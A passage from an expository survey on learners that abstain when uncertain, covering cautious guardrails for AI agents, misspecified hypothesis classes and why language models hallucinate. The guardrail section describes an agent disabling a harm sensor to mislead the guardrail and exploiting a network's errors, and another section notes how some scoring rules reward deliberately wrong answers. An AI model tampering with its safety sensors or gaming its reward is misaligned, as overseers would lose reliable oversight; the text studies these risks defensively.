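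An agent with no mentor to ask can sometimes do nothing instead. In Liaw and Plaut (2025), *Learning When Not to Learn*, abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. Unlike a KWIK learner, the agent learns nothing by abstaining. It knows only that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation.

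An agent that acts in the first round whatever it sees can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to experiment, and it may lose a great deal either by acting or by always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results show harm. For i.i.d. inputs, its average regret goes to zero, though very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions.

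### Bounding the risk of a single action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply the imitator's caution to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It selects the plausible theories by the same rule as before and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

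Suppose three theories have weights of 90, 7 and 3 per cent, and the risk of an action is 0.1 per cent under the first, 2 per cent under the second and 60 per cent under the third. The weighted average is about 2 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an average risk above 5 per cent would allow this one. The cautious guardrail blocks it if the third theory is plausible enough to keep.

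If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action. This holds even when the data are not i.i.d. When they are i.i.d., the guardrail can use a simpler rule, which is to pick the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. After some number of examples, this theory never underestimates the risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough, so this guardrail, like Gold's learner, can't detect when it has converged.

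An experiment tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers and 1,024 theories about how well each lever pays. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With a small α, the cautious guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked almost nothing and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, although the weighted average has no comparable guarantee.

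Limiting the risk of each action can also leave the total risk high. Even a guardrail using the true theory led to many explosions when it allowed pulls with a risk of up to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent each, 25 pulls have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

The guardrail also needs data about harm, which an agent might tamper with. While the sensor works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can favour the first over the second. If an agent disables the sensor, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, however, the guardrail will probably still hold both theories when an agent first tries to tamper. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block that attempt.

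Bengio and colleagues left open how to compute the weights, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to keep the guardrail from blocking too much. They also asked what happens when a neural network only approximates the calculation, since an agent could learn to exploit the network's errors.

This work is part of Bengio's programme to build a "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain without pursuing goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan as training a system from scratch to approximate Bayesian probabilities, partly so that it can act as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues ask whether such a predictor could itself be dangerous.

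They argue that to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and the proposed training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary errors from too little data or computing power, or misuse by people. It also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities, which may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The design requires a program that separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true" throughout the training data, and the paper specifies what that program must do but not how to build it.

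The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it looks too much riskier than abstaining. Because it relies on a single estimate of the probability of harm, it loses the protection of the most cautious plausible theory. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities and having it judge each action by the upper end, then deploy, abstain or defer. If the range covered all three theories in the example above, its upper end would be 60 per cent, and the guardrail would not let the action through.

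## When the truth lies outside the hypothesis class

A guardrail that acts on the highest risk under any plausible theory can still underestimate the danger if none of the theories it considers is true. This is a case of misspecification, in which the target function is not in the hypothesis class.

In a 2016 MIRI talk, Jessica Taylor argues that misspecification is normal for a learner that has to model the real world, because the universe is too large for the learner to hold a complete hypothesis about it. The learner is also part of the universe, so a complete hypothesis would have to describe the computer running the learner.

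### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose the substance that melts at 45 degrees also boils at 100, so it is liquid only between those temperatures. The learner now has to predict whether it is liquid at a given temperature, but still assumes that one threshold separates "not liquid" from "liquid".

The four readings are the same as before ("not liquid" at 10 and 25 degrees, "liquid" at 60 and 80). Every threshold that fits them gives "liquid" at 150 degrees, so the learner answers "liquid" and is wrong.

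More readings below 100 degrees would shrink the disputed gap around 45, so the learner would abstain less often, but its answer at 150 would stay the same. Balcan and colleagues' learner, which gives a radius with each answer, is even more misleading here. The radius is the distance to the disputed temperatures, so it grows as the input gets further from the data, from 90 degrees at 150 to 440 degrees at 500. Their guarantee explicitly excludes target functions outside the class.

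### The empty version space

The unanimity rule has one built-in check on the learner's assumptions. If a reading shows that the substance is not liquid at 120 degrees, no threshold fits both that reading and the one at 80. The version space is then empty, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

This alarm may come late. If on average one reading in 1,000 is above the boiling point, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 independent readings include none. The alarm will never come if the laboratory never heats anything above 100 degrees.

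Noisy labels make the alarm much less useful, because the learner has to keep hypotheses that make a few errors. Suppose it tolerates up to 10 errors in 1,000 readings, and five readings come from above the boiling point. The threshold at 45 gets only those five wrong, so the learner keeps it. All the other thresholds it keeps also give "liquid" at 150. The learner can't tell whether the five readings are correct and the substance is a gas, or they are faulty and it is a liquid.

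Balcan and colleagues prove that, for a given tolerance, no learner can safely answer on more inputs than those where all the tolerated hypotheses agree. "Safely" means only that the answer matches every tolerated hypothesis, not that it is correct. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) show that, with high probability, a learner can achieve a similar property on noisy data, called pointwise competitiveness, which means that every answer it gives matches that of the best hypothesis in the class. A learner could meet this standard and still be wrong at 150 degrees, where the best threshold gives "liquid".

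Both results belong to agnostic learning. According to *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, it is called agnostic because the designers of these algorithms give up the belief that nature has a simple explanation.

### Learners that see the truth only when they ask

A KWIK learner, which sees the true label only after abstaining, predicts "liquid" at 150 degrees and never finds out that it was wrong.

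With two labels, a KWIK learner that follows the unanimity rule never empties its version space. It abstains only when each label is predicted by at least one surviving hypothesis, so some hypothesis survives whichever label is true. Each abstention still eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times even if every hypothesis is false. With 200 possible thresholds, it abstains at most 199 times, and it may then be wrong about every temperature above 100 forever. The Bayesian imitator described earlier has a similar weakness, because it stops asking for help once its leading models agree.

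An online learner that always sees the true label would at least discover its mistakes. But if the labels need not follow any hypothesis in the class, an adversary can make every prediction wrong, so the number of mistakes has no finite limit. *Agnostic Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) studies which classes are learnable in this setting. Its guarantees compare the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis in the class.

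In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extend the KWIK definition to learners that can only approximate their environment. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. But learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

Suppose a delivery robot has a finite list H of models that predict travel times, and one of them is never off by more than half a minute. The robot abstains whenever the remaining models' predictions differ by more than a minute, and otherwise predicts the midpoint of their range. After each abstention, it sees the true time and discards every model that was off by more than half a minute. This removes at least one model, because two predictions more than a minute apart can't both be within half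 a minute of the truth. The robot never discards the good model, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times, and all its predictions are within one minute of the truth.

This requires the robot to know the half-minute figure and to have a model that is nearly right everywhere, but the threshold at 45 degrees is exactly right up to 100 and completely wrong above it.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for learning a controller when none of the candidate models matches the real system. The method finds a near-optimal policy if some model has a low training error and the learner has access to a good exploration distribution. Without good exploration, a robot's model could have a low training error only because the robot had never entered a corridor where the model predicts badly.

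### The square-root penalty

Often the best hypothesis in the class is good but not perfect. If it is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, and the training and test data come from the same distribution, a learner with enough examples can reduce its error to little more than η.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot match this. Suppose some hypothesis has an error of at most η on both the training and the test data. Even if the learner knows η, there is a case in which its expected error on test inputs plus its expected abstention rate on training inputs is at least √(η/8). This lower bound is 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent, and 0.35 per cent, or 35 times η, when η is 0.01 per cent.

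The earlier example of a drug and a bacterium can illustrate the proof, with η set to 2 per cent. Ten rare strains each make up 1 per cent of the training samples, and a common strain makes up the rest. Under every hypothesis in the class, exactly one strain is resistant. One of the rare strains is in fact resistant, but a faulty test in the training laboratory reports that the drug works on it too. All the training labels are therefore "works", and the true rule contradicts 1 per cent of them. The test laboratory gets only the ten rare strains, in equal proportions, and its labels are accurate.

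The data contain no clue about which strain is resistant, so the learner has three basic options:

- If it abstains on all ten rare strains, it abstains on 10 per cent of the training distribution.
- If it answers "works" for all ten, it is wrong on 10 per cent of the test distribution.
- If it answers "resistant" for all ten, it is wrong on 90 per cent of the test distribution.

Mixing the first two options doesn't help, because abstaining on a strain adds one percentage point to the total, and answering "works" for it adds the same amount in expected error.

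The square root comes from the number of rare strains. With *k* strains that each make up a share η/2 of the training data, abstaining on all of them carries a penalty of *k*η/2, while answering "works" carries a penalty of 1/*k*. The adversary does best by making these equal, which means setting *k* to √(2/η), so that both penalties are √(η/2). (The bound in the theorem is half of this because *k* must be a whole number.) More data would not reduce either penalty, whereas the √(*d*/*n*) penalty in ordinary PQ learning shrinks as the number of examples grows.

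A modified version of Rejectron comes close to this limit. The original never rejects a training example, so it excludes any rule that contradicts the training labels, even if that rule is true. The modified version lowers the weight of each training example to Λ, which lets it use a rule that differs from its own hypothesis on some training inputs if the rule differs on more than Λ times as many test inputs. With unlimited data, its error rate on the test distribution is at most 8Λη + 2η, and its abstention rate on the training distribution is at most 2/Λ. Setting Λ to 1/√(8η) makes both bounds on the order of √η.

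The constants are large. If η is 0.01 per cent, the guarantee allows errors of up to 2.8 per cent and abstentions of up to 5.7 per cent. If η is 2 per cent, these rise to 44 and 80 per cent, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. The learner also has to know η to choose Λ, which ordinary agnostic learning does not require.

Random noise is much less harmful if the truth is in the class. If each label is wrong with some probability below one half, independently of the others, the errors average out and the true rule fits best with enough data. Goldwasser and colleagues use extra examples to correct the training labels before running the original Rejectron, so its limits again shrink as the data grow. However, for a class of VC dimension 4, correcting 10,000 labels with 95 per cent confidence takes on the order of 250 billion extra examples when up to 10 per cent of the labels are wrong.

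### Enlarging the class

An obvious remedy is to add more hypotheses. The table shows what the unanimity rule does with three classes of increasing size after the same four readings.

| Liquid temperatures according to the hypotheses | At 15° | At 40° | At 70° | At 90° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above a threshold | Not liquid | Abstains | Liquid | Liquid | Liquid (wrong) |
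| One interval, with or without an upper end | Not liquid | Abstains | Liquid | Abstains | Abstains |
| Up to two such intervals | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

Letting the interval have an upper end corrects the mistake at 150 degrees, but the learner now also abstains at 90. Allowing a second interval makes it abstain at every temperature it hasn't measured, because a narrow liquid band could lie between 10 and 25 degrees, or a narrow gap between 60 and 80. As with the vibrating machine, thousands more readings with the same pattern would not help.

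Large classes also make it harder to prove guarantees about a learner. Arbital notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to establish for classes more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a set of linear predictors.

### A grain of truth

A Bayesian learner can include unlikely hypotheses without giving them all a veto. Taylor's talk considers a learner whose prior Q may differ from an unknown "true" prior P, from which the real rule is drawn. The aim is for the learner to do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P. She proposes the condition

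Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*.

This "grain of truth" condition means that Q can't give negligible probability to any rule that is likely under P. Equivalently, Q is a mixture in which P has weight 1/*k*, although the learner isn't told which component is P.

The condition implies that any event is at most *k* times as probable under P as under Q. A learner can use this bound to decide cautiously when to answer. Suppose Q gives a total probability of 0.1 per cent to rules under which the substance boils, while P gives them 50 per cent. If the two priors otherwise agree, *k* is 500. To keep the true probability of a wrong answer below 1 per cent, the learner should answer only when it estimates that probability to be below 0.002 per cent. If it estimates a 0.05 per cent chance that the substance isn't liquid at 150 degrees, it should abstain.

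But the learner has to know *k*, or at least an upper limit on it, and a large *k* makes it abstain very often. The grain-of-truth condition also protects only against a badly weighted prior, not against a missing hypothesis, because it requires Q to give some weight to every rule that might be true. If Q contains only thresholds and P includes boiling, no value of *k* is large enough.

Taylor described the work as incomplete. Initial results suggested a learner could do fairly well under this condition and avoid catastrophic behaviour, at least in some settings such as online supervised learning.

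### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism partly to deal with missing hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. It makes no prediction about an observation if its members between them assign that observation every possible probability. For example, the set of all distributions makes no predictions.

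The true distribution only has to be in the set. One such hypothesis might be that the substance is not liquid below 45 degrees and is liquid from 45 to 90, with no claim about higher temperatures. This hypothesis is true whether or not the substance boils at 100.

An infra-Bayesian learner chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the distributions its hypothesis allows. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1. At 70 degrees every distribution in the set gives "liquid", so the learner answers. At 150 degrees each answer is certain to be wrong under some distribution in the set, and choosing by coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5, so the learner abstains.

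However, the learner may also have the full threshold hypothesis, which says that the substance is liquid at every temperature above 45 degrees. Readings below 90 degrees can't favour either hypothesis. If the learner gives 95 per cent of its prior weight to the full threshold hypothesis, the expected loss from answering "liquid" at 150 degrees is only 0.05, so it gives that answer, which is wrong. Partial hypotheses can represent ignorance about high temperatures, but the prior still has to give them enough weight. It is also unclear whether infra-Bayesian learning will be computationally feasible for complex problems.

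### Can a human-level learner have a guarantee?

All these remedies require someone to describe a class or a prior in a form that allows proofs. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that this will be possible for learners as capable as people, because such learners would have to discover concepts that nobody has listed. His example is an AI in a world where no one has yet invented the concept of informational entropy.

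Byrnes thinks that finding such concepts takes an active search, in which the learner chooses what to think about and finds out which ways of thinking are useful. A learner that searches this way has its own goals, which may conflict with what the designers want. Any proof that it performs well would therefore have to show that it has the right goals, which is already most of the alignment problem. He expects that either nobody will prove guarantees for human-level learners, or the proofs will cover only algorithms designed specifically to solve the alignment problem.

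Kosoy replies that a theorem about every member of a class doesn't require anyone to imagine each member. The programmers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, didn't anticipate the strategies it discovered. She also argues that although no algorithm can learn everything, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, human brains and deep learning succeed on a huge range of problems. So there must be some space of hypotheses that they are good at learning, and bounds on how well they learn them. She thinks their generality suggests that this space has a simple description. As a first step towards finding one, she cites work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer neural networks can learn.

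Byrnes points out that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo. Kosoy answers that this doesn't mean that none exists.

Kosoy is right that successful learners must suit some class of problems, but a list of the problems they happen to solve would also be such a class. A useful guarantee needs a description of the class that people can check a new problem against before they trust the learner with it. The success of brains and neural networks is weaker evidence that such a description exists than that the class exists. Also, the bounds she has in mind limit average regret under a prior, so a learner can satisfy such a bound and still answer "liquid" at 150 degrees if the prior makes boiling improbable enough.

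## Whether language models know what they do not know

Language models learn well without any known guarantee that they will. In pretraining, developers adjust a model until it gives high probability to the documents in a huge collection. The model can then write text by sampling from its probabilities. Post-training turns this "base model" into an assistant, for instance by rewarding good answers. The assistant can abstain by writing "I don't know", but it often writes a plausible falsehood instead, known as a hallucination.

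In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no rule that a learner could pick up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Data about other people's lunches give no information about that person's lunch. Unseen facts of this kind are like the unseen inputs in the no-free-lunch theorems, so a learner that must not err has to abstain on them.

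But a good predictor of text can't ignore them, because people keep writing about new lunches. Suppose a fifth of the lunch reports in the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in those documents. A report removed at random then has a one in five chance of stating a fact that the remaining documents don't contain. The next new report is in much the same position, so it has about a one in five chance of stating something new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

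Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives statements a certain probability, they appear in real text with that probability on average. A calibrated model has to give about a fifth of its probability to lunches that don't appear in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

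With probability 99 per cent over training sets, the model's hallucination rate is at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *F* is the number of true facts, *H* the number of possible false ones, and *n* the number of training documents. For a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The proof assumes that documents are independent, contain at most one such fact each and never state a falsehood, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real training text is less clean, which would normally make matters worse.

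The bound doesn't apply to facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, and it is low for facts that usually appear several times. Titles of published articles appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that models may still do so partly because of their limited capacity.

A developer can also give up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It is badly calibrated in this sense because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. The theorem therefore applies to systems that imitate text faithfully, which an assistant doesn't have to do.

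### From judging answers to writing them

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to errors of every kind by comparing writing with judging. In their judging task, half of the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are wrong ones picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong responses. Then

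(error rate in writing) ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid responses and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and real text give to the accepted responses.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a wrong response, the model writes that response with probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects valid responses that make up a tenth of real text, the model gives the accepted responses only about nine tenths of its probability, provided δ is small. The remaining tenth is on rejected responses, and most of it must be on wrong ones, because there are few valid responses and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|. The factor of 2 appears because valid and wrong responses each make up half of the judging task.

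Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted responses too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would fit the training text better, and training would normally make such a simple improvement.

Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent. A model that misjudges the validity of 10 per cent of responses will therefore give wrong responses at a rate of at least 19.5 per cent minus δ.

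The known causes of classification errors also apply to language models. One is missing data, for which Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the earlier bound that allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. If a model is trained on a billion examples, and a fifth of them are birthdays that appear only once, then with δ = 0 it gives a wrong date at least about 19 per cent of the time.

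A language model can also be wrong because it is misspecified. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on.

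A better model can remove errors of this type. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it has never seen, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" never earns it. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained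 a hallucination.

They propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when *p* is above the confidence threshold *t*. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so it takes nine right answers to make up for it.

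Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers, all of them correct, and has a 30 per cent chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will on average get 12 right and 28 wrong.

| Confidence target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses on the 40 | Score if it abstains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
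| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | 60 |

Exams such as India's JEE and, in the past, the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence target in the instructions, because one model can then be the best at every target. If the target is hidden, the ranking depends on how much each model guesses. They also want the main benchmarks to make this change, including SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. A few special tests for hallucination would have little influence while all the others reward guessing.

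The rule rewards a model for acting on its confidence but doesn't make that confidence accurate. It also allows errors whenever the target *t* is below 1. When *t* is 0.9, a model can follow the rule perfectly and still get nearly a tenth of its answers wrong. Only an infinite penalty for wrong answers would require a model to be right whenever it answers, as a reliable learner is.

### Detecting hallucinations from outside

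If a model doesn't flag its own falsehoods, another program might be able to. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that reads true statements one at a time, in any order, such that every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and one of these worlds is the real one. After reading each statement, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement, and its guesses must eventually be right and stay right.

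They prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world in the limit from the same statements, in Gold's sense. A learner that eventually settles on the real world can check more and more of the model's output against it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can use it to test worlds. It picks the first world on its list that contains everything it has read and that the detector would pass if a language model stated everything true in that world. Reading rules out worlds that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out worlds that contain all the true statements but also some false ones.

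Few collections of worlds allow this. Suppose every statement has the form "n is on the secret list", where n is a whole number. The list contains either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or only those from some negative cut-off upwards. The language model generates this statement for every whole number.

An adversary first shows the detector only numbers from −1 upwards. If −1 were the cut-off, the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually raise an alarm. When it does, the adversary starts to include −2, waits for the next alarm, includes −3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the model was not hallucinating, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. If the detector instead stops raising alarms at some point, the adversary can stop adding lower numbers, and the detector then fails to flag a model that is hallucinating.

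(Karbasi and colleagues' own example is a collection in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. They say that detection is impossible there, but this seems to be a slip. The largest number that divides everything seen so far eventually equals the unknown number, so a learner can identify the world.)

Writing only true statements is much easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a generator can learn from valid examples alone to produce new valid ones, with no errors after some point. In the example of the secret list, it can output positive numbers it has not yet seen, but it then never outputs the negative ones. Later work by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas shows that for many collections, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements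 or leave out some valid ones.

Detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector is given labelled falsehoods. The detector flags the model as soon as it finds a labelled falsehood that the model can output. Every false output of the model eventually appears with its label, so the detector will flag any model that has one.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. If the labels are correct, the alarms are always correct. But an all-clear means only that nobody has yet labelled one of the model's errors, and the next label could overturn it. The theorem also assumes that someone will eventually label every possible falsehood, which no team of experts will do.

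### Making claims less specific

Someone who doesn't know an exact date of birth can still say "sometime in autumn". Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply this idea to language models. They treat a statement as a prediction set containing every possibility that would make it true, so a vaguer statement is a larger set. They then use conformal prediction to determine how far to weaken a model's output so that it is correct with a chosen probability.

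The method works with any language model without access to its internal workings, and needs only a few answers checked by people. On factual questions and mathematical problems, it gave guarantees of 80 to 90 per cent while keeping most of the original output.

As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds only if new questions are exchangeable with the checked ones, and only on average, so the errors could all fall on questions about obscure people.

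### Training on two answers

A person asked about digit 24 of π might say "It's a 6" or "That's an even number". Because people can answer in many ways, a model may give each sentence a low probability even when it has learned the digit, so a low probability alone doesn't show ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ignorance from this variation in answers by training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then is given that answer and predicts the second. If the model has already learned how people answer the question, the first answer doesn't help it predict the second. If its prediction changes, it hadn't fully learned how people answer, and the researchers call this use of the first answer "cheating".

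A model might give a coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. If it assigns all its probability to the coin being fair, one toss won't change its prediction for the next. If it instead considers two cases equally likely, that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, then one head raises its probability of another to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying the first probability by the rise gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the difference between the model's first estimate and the coin's true probability of heads.

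For longer answers, Johnson and colleagues divide the probability the model assigns to an answer by the probability it assigns to the same answer when given it as the first of the pair. For an unknown birthday, the probability of a particular date rises from 1/365 to nearly 1, so the ratio is about 1/365. For a known digit of π that people describe in ten equally common ways, the probability of each description is 1/10 in both cases, so the ratio is 1. If a system answers only when this ratio is at least 0.95, at most 5 per cent of its answers will be ones that the people it learned from would never give.

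The guarantee requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, but the true rule doesn't have to be in the model's hypothesis class. Johnson and colleagues show that ensembles and Bayesian methods can become confidently wrong when their assumptions fail, while a model trained on pairs still shows a large gap where it fits badly. For yes-or-no answers, a held-out set of pairs can correct a miscalibrated model without assuming anything about the true rule.

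They tested this on the π task with a small transformer, drawing 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit. Choosing answers by the ratio also gave more answers with fewer falsehoods than the usual alternatives, such as keeping the most probable sentences. But the ratio was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it was about 10,000 or more, mostly when the sampled answer was malformed. The researchers therefore rejected answers whose ratio was far from 1 in either direction.

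In another test, a model imitated experts who walk across a frozen lake and always know where the ice is unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Because the experts often cross, plain imitation sometimes produced a path across the lake that might be unsafe when the model couldn't see the patch. The ratio was low for such paths, and the model took a safe route around the lake instead.

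The main obstacle is collecting two independent answers to each question from people who know, because ordinary text rarely contains such pairs. The method also treats these people's answers as the truth, so it can't reveal an error that they all share.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and change the reward to

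(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (*q* − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))².

If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model's reported confidence *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model reports 60 per cent confidence and 0.2 if it reports 100 per cent.

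Some penalties for false confidence can make a model score better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50 per cent chance of being right and reports that confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward that avoids this problem exists whenever the penalty is bounded and favours honest reports.

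They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy and the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Confidence gap | Accuracy, six other datasets | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
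| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On unfamiliar questions, training with the usual reward widened the gap, while training with the new one halved it. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that grading shapes how models handle uncertainty. Changing the reward helped more than changing the instructions. When the model trained with the usual reward was asked to think about its uncertainty before reporting it, the gap on familiar questions shrank only from 37 to 34 points.

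The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under the reward on the questions used in training, and training may not achieve it. On other questions, a gap of 21 points is still large, so a user who acts only on answers with a stated confidence of 90 per cent could be wrong far more often than one time in ten. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

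### What tests of recent models show

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true and measured their confidence by the probability they assigned to the reply "true". In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after post-training.

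Models do not always abstain when they detect that a question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention 24 per cent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognise internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it cannot. The failure therefore seems to come at least partly from what training rewards.

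In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right. Only three models scored above zero at the launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

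The table separates right answers, wrong answers and other responses, which are mostly abstentions. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates in the launch paper for the first two models, and from the accuracy and net scores in later rankings by Artificial Analysis for the other two.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
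| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 9% |

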